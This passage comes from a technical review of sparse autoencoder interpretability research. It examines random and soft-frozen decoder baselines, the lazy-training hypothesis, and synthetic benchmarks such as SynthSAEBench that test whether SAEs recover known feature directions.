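0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × √(1 − 0.09²) ≈ 0.67.

The paper does not include this calculation, which changes how the baseline should be understood. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a rotation of 37 degrees, which is not negligible. For a typical feature, a Frozen Decoder vector has a cosine of at most 0.09, whereas a Soft-Frozen vector can have a cosine more than seven times as high.

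The team is still right that no Soft-Frozen vector recovers a feature by the standard used elsewhere in the paper, which is also a cosine of 0.8. To meet that standard, a vector would have to start with a cosine of at least 0.28 with the feature, and the same bound puts the probability that any of the 73,728 vectors does so at about 10⁻³⁵. So the Soft-Frozen Decoder lacks accurate individual features, though training can still change its vectors substantially.

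Several latents together can make up for the inaccuracy. Suppose ten latents are active for the same concept, each with a decoder vector of 0.8 sᵢ + 0.6 f and an activation of 1. Their learned parts add up to 6f. Their random parts are nearly orthogonal to one another, so they add up to a vector of length only about 0.8 × √10, or 2.5. The cosine between the sum and f is then

6 / √(6² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.92.

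An editing mask can transfer all ten latents at once, so the edit can be accurate even if each latent is inaccurate on its own. If Soft-Frozen SAEs spread concepts over groups of similar latents, that would also fit their weak probing results. Going from one latent to five raised the trained SAE's accuracy by 0.128 but the Soft-Frozen SAE's by only 0.064, as we would expect if the extra latents mostly repeated the first. The published results don't include a direct check for such groups, but it would be easy to compare the activations of latents with similar learned parts.

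A stricter limit leaves less to learn. For a feature orthogonal to the starting vector, the highest possible cosine is √(1 − τ²):

| Limit on the cosine with the start | Highest cosine with an orthogonal feature |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |

The learned part shrinks to 0.09, which the best random vector achieves without training, only when the limit is about 0.996. Good scores under a limit of 0.99 would therefore be much stronger evidence for the team's interpretation than good scores at 0.8. The fully frozen version lost most of its editing ability and a third of its explained variance.

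### Lazy training

The team chose the limit of 0.8 because an ordinary SAE had reached most of its final explained variance while most of its decoder vectors were still close to their starting directions. In this JumpReLU SAE, which had an L0 of 160, explained variance was 0.80 after 5% of the training steps and 0.86 at the end. After 10% of the steps, it was 0.82, and the cosines between the decoder vectors and their starting directions were still mostly around 0.8 or higher.

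Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs are in a lazy training regime, a term from neural network theory for training that greatly reduces the loss while barely changing the weights. On this hypothesis, an SAE mainly learns to use its initial random directions efficiently, and its final dictionary reflects the random seed as much as the language model. The Soft-Frozen Decoder tests this by keeping the decoder close to its random initialization throughout training.

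The hypothesis is plausible for the first part of training, but the evidence covers only the first 10%. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* showed in a small model that directions can keep changing long after reconstruction stops improving. The cosines at the end of training would be more informative than those at 5% or 10%.

Agreement between seeds also limits how close a trained SAE's latents can have stayed to their random starting vectors. Suppose two SAEs start from unrelated random vectors, and one latent in each moves towards the same feature f until its cosine with its start falls to the Soft-Frozen limit of 0.8. The two decoder vectors are then about 0.8 s₁ + 0.6 f and 0.8 s₂ + 0.6 f, and the cosine between them is only about 0.6², or 0.36. Paulo and Belrose counted 42% of latents on Pythia-160M as shared, and these had cosines of at least 0.7. To reach 0.7 in this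 way, each vector must have moved until its cosine with its start was about 0.55 or lower, so a large share of those latents had moved well beyond the Soft-Frozen limit.

The remaining 58% of latents could have stayed closer to their starting directions. If so, lazy training might explain much of the disagreement between seeds, because some latents would settle on directions determined by the data while others would stay near where they started. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were smaller and trained for longer, on an MLP, so the proportions on Gemma may be quite different. Measuring how far each latent moved and whether it reappears with another seed would test this.

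Even if some latents' decoder vectors stay near their initial values, those latents can still be meaningful, because the encoder vector determines what a latent responds to and can move freely. The hypothesis is a bigger problem for researchers who treat decoder vectors as the model's own directions, for example to steer its behaviour or to compare dictionaries by cosine similarity.

### A protocol and a more cautious conclusion

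The revised paper turns the baselines into a protocol for anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE and uses standard measures to argue that it learns meaningful features:

1. Train all three baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE, using cov vectors for the Frozen Decoder and iso vectors for the others.
2. Evaluate everything on the measures that support the argument.
3. Use several seeds if possible, to check that the gaps are stable.
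4. Interpret the gap on each measure separately instead of declaring an overall pass or fail.

The last step is a sensible response to the results, since the Frozen Decoder keeps most of the trained SAE's advantage in probing but little of it in editing. The protocol is also practical, since it adds only three training runs per SAE. It would be better with a floor for every measure. Running the editing test with an empty mask would have shown that scores on Llama start from about 0.485. Reporting Cause and Isolation separately would also help. For probing, Chanin found that a newer version of the test with 113 datasets was much less noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for one latent, so it could detect far smaller gaps between baselines and trained SAEs.

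The revision also changed the paper's conclusion. The February abstract suggested that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", a judgement that also relied on a synthetic experiment in which SAEs recovered few of the known features. The new abstract, listed on the ICML 2026 site under the title *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, concludes that current metrics "are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features". Heap and colleagues had narrowed their claim in much the same way, from one about SAEs to one about the metrics.

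The new conclusion fits the evidence better. It holds most clearly for auto-interpretability, where an SAE with no accurate individual features in its decoder scored within 0.03 of a trained one. The abstract still says that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is too strong for five-latent probing, for explained variance and for the overall performance of every baseline.

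## Recovery of known features in synthetic data

The frozen baselines showed that a dictionary can score well on real activations even if many of its directions are largely random. They cannot show how close a fully trained SAE comes to the model's own features, because nobody knows what those features are. In the board game models, researchers knew which facts the model had to track, but not which directions represented them. With synthetic activations, researchers choose the directions themselves. They add up a few directions at a time to make activation vectors, train an SAE on these vectors, and compare its decoder vectors with the directions they chose.

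Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge described an early test of this kind in 2022, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They used twice as many random directions as dimensions. Some directions occurred more often than others, and some tended to occur together. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered almost all the directions, even when its dictionary was several times too large. They measured recovery with MMCS, averaged over the true directions. They also warned that an SAE with too weak a penalty could reconstruct its input well but recover the features poorly.

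### Four SAEs and 3,200 random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues argue that two features per dimension make the problem too easy, since SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated each activation vector as

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ.

Here fᵢ is a feature's direction, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength, which is usually close to 1. Features are active independently of each other. In one version, every feature is active on 0.625% of samples. In the other, the frequencies have a long tail, ranging from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. Both versions average about 20 active features per sample.

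The team trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs its input several times, first from the start of its dictionary, then from longer parts, and finally from all of it, which favors placing general features first. Every SAE had the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct target L0 (20). A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder vector was above 0.8.

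With constant frequencies, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK found 3), while TopK recovered 99.9%. With long-tailed frequencies, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. They found almost only the most frequent features, although Matryoshka missed some of these and found a few more of medium frequency.

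Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of k active latents on every sample, which leaves fewer alternative solutions. This is plausible, but the gap is still surprising, because the number of active features varies between samples (with a standard deviation of about 4.5) and TopK, unlike BatchTopK and JumpReLU, cannot adjust to that. The difference may therefore have more to do with how training proceeds than with what each type of SAE can represent.

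### How a wrong dictionary can still reconstruct well

As the frozen baselines showed, a large random dictionary can reconstruct a good deal. That remains true with only 20 active latents, even if the encoder chooses them all at once. Take any vector in 100 dimensions and 3,200 random directions. The 20 directions closest to the vector have an average cosine with it of about 0.28. If we add them up, their components along the vector total 20 × 0.28 = 5.6. Their other components point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 4.3. With the right scaling, the sum captures

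5.6² / (5.6² + 4.3²) ≈ 0.63

of the vector's squared length. An SAE can do this without learning any directions, by using the same random vectors in its encoder and decoder. For the Gemma SAEs, the same calculation gives 0.41, close to the 0.43 that the Frozen Decoder reached with fully random vectors. The three unsuccessful SAEs' score of 0.67 is therefore only slightly better than random directions can achieve.

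The true directions would not do much better with this simple encoder. Suppose all active features have a strength of 1. The dot product of an active feature with x is then 1 on average, but the other active features add interference with a standard deviation of about 0.44. This interference gives about 40 of the roughly 3,180 inactive features a dot product above 1. If the encoder picks the 20 largest dot products, only about seven belong to active features, and the reconstruction explains roughly 70% of the variance. Finding the true directions would therefore do little to reduce an SAE's reconstruction error in this experiment, although TopK's success shows that training can still find them.

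Unequal feature frequencies also contribute to the gap between reconstruction and recovery. In the long-tailed version, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE can therefore miss the rarest half with almost no loss of explained variance.

On real activations, a few extreme values can have a similar effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in some models up to 99.9% of the variance lies along the first principal component. A dictionary can then explain 99.96% of the total variance while leaving 33% of the variance outside that component unexplained. Delisle and Tan also removed the component before training SAEs and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In affected models, this raised the overlap between the 50 most important latents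 of SAEs from separate runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Near-perfect reconstruction does not guarantee recovery in synthetic data either. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) studied nested features, which tend to occur together, across many dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but the median cosine between a learned direction and its best match was typically 0.5 to 0.7, far below the study's criterion of 0.95. About ten times as many latents as features were active. The SAEs must have reconstructed so well partly because of these extra latents, an advantage that was not available in the experiment with L0 fixed at 20.

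### A larger benchmark with related features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a standard synthetic test in which features depend on one another. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and two features with the same parent can't be active together. Weak random correlations connect features across the whole dictionary, and the frequencies range from 40% to 0.05%. The set-up compares with the previous one as follows:

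| | Independent features | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Active features per sample, on average | 20 | 34 |
| Average cosine of a feature with its closest neighbour, ignoring sign | about 0.36 | about 0.15 |
| Latents in the SAE | 3,200 | 4,096 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately give the SAEs fewer latents than there are true features, because they assume that a language model always has more features than an SAE has latents. They measure recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the absolute cosines. They also use F1 to test whether a latent is active on the same samples as its closest feature.

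Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose one latent at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next, had the highest explained variance but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, the explained variance of the Matching Pursuit SAEs rose while their MCC and F1 fell. More overlap gives a one-at-a-time search more ways to combine wrong directions into a good reconstruction. For the other types, more overlap lowered explained variance.

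The best F1 of any SAE was about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained on labels for the 4,096 most frequent features, averaged 0.974, so the vectors contained the information in a form a linear classifier could use. An SAE can evidently do worse than a probe even when every feature is a single direction. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared SAEs with ordinary probes on real activations.

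Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, with these results:

| SAE | Explained variance, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | MMCS, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK again performs best, and the team takes the table as confirmation of its first experiment, though the two agree only partly. All the MMCS values are well above the chance level of about 0.14, so even the weaker SAEs learned something about the true directions. At each k, SAEs that explain more variance also tend to have a higher MMCS. But SAEs that explain the same share of variance can differ widely in how well they recover the true directions. TopK at k = 20 and BatchTopK at k = 100 both explain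 about 89% of the variance, but their MMCS values are 0.644 and 0.489.

Only 34 features are active on average, so the higher MMCS at k = 100 doesn't mean that 100 is the right number of active latents. MMCS compares directions without checking when the latents are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a higher L0 makes latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but activate more often when those features are absent.

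It is also unclear whether the MMCS values are averages over features or over latents. According to the paper, the SAEs had the same settings as before, which would mean 3,200 latents for 16,384 features. Each latent would then have to match about five features, and a vector midway between five nearly orthogonal directions has a cosine of only about 0.45 with each. TopK's 0.825 must therefore come from a larger dictionary or from an average over latents. An average over latents could be high even if most features had no match.

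The two studies disagree most about Matryoshka, which is the best of five types in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's study and the worst of four in Korznikov and colleagues'. Training settings may explain the disagreement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted the loss that revives Matryoshka's inactive latents and found that this improved recovery, especially at low L0. They also adjusted JumpReLU's settings for synthetic data. The failures that Korznikov and colleagues report may therefore be partly due to particular training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's five types did not include plain TopK, so their results can't confirm its lead in the other study.

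### Testing the usual measures against known features

Synthetic data can also show whether the measures that researchers use on language models track recovery. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on SynthSAEBench and compared their scores on such measures with their MCC. Sparse probing generally ranked the SAEs in a similar order to MCC, but it stopped distinguishing between them long before recovery was complete. With 16 latents per probe, probes on nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 0.99 accuracy, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

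Two other measures did worse. At its usual setting, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with MCC. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect dictionary with the true directions and activations scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. These two measures gave opposite results when Karvonen and colleagues compared trained and randomised Pythia models, so neither result should be given much weight.

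Chanin could not test auto-interpretability or causal editing with synthetic data. The synthetic features are random directions, which have no meaning for a language model to describe, and there is no model whose answers could change after an edit. Synthetic features therefore can't validate the description scores used in many comparisons with random baselines.

### Whether real features are harder to recover

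Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that features in real networks are not independent. They argue that, because three of the four types fail even in the simple case, a more realistic test "would only increase the difficulty". This does not follow, because it would change several things, and some of the changes could make recovery easier.

Synthetic data can differ from a real residual stream in how much its features overlap. For random directions of equal strength, the ratio between a feature's own contribution to its dot product and the interference from other features is about √(n/k), where n is the number of dimensions and k the number of active features. This ratio is 2.2 for the 100-dimensional test with independent features and 4.8 for SynthSAEBench. It would be 3.8 for Gemma if 160 features were active at a time in its 2,304 dimensions. The true number of active features is unknown,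 but the 100-dimensional test may well be more crowded than a real residual stream. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that even a billion features in a model of Gemma's size would overlap only about as much as those in SynthSAEBench.

Other realistic properties could make recovery harder. An SAE can improve its reconstruction by merging features that often occur together, and features with related meanings may have similar directions, which are difficult to separate. In SynthSAEBench, stronger correlations slightly lowered F1 and had a mixed effect on MCC, but overlap had larger effects.

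Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum test, arguing that an SAE that fails when every feature is a single direction is unlikely to work in a real model. They admit that they don't know how many features a model has, how strongly these are correlated, or whether some concepts take up more than one direction. An SAE could therefore fail because the benchmark is wrong about something else, such as how much features overlap.

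TopK's advantage on synthetic data did not carry over to real activations. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs, like the other types, remained competitive with their fully trained version when parts of them were frozen. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's better recovery is an artefact of the synthetic set-up. Their evidence is indirect because, as they argue themselves, the benchmark scores don't measure recovery. The trained TopK SAE might have found many more of the model's features than its frozen versions and still scored about the same.

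Agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds is more informative. Two dictionaries that each recover almost every feature must be almost identical, but Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs agreed less across seeds than ReLU SAEs did on real activations. TopK SAEs are therefore unlikely to recover close to 99.9% of the features in a language model. But if their success depends on the synthetic set-up, the near-total failure of the other three types may too.
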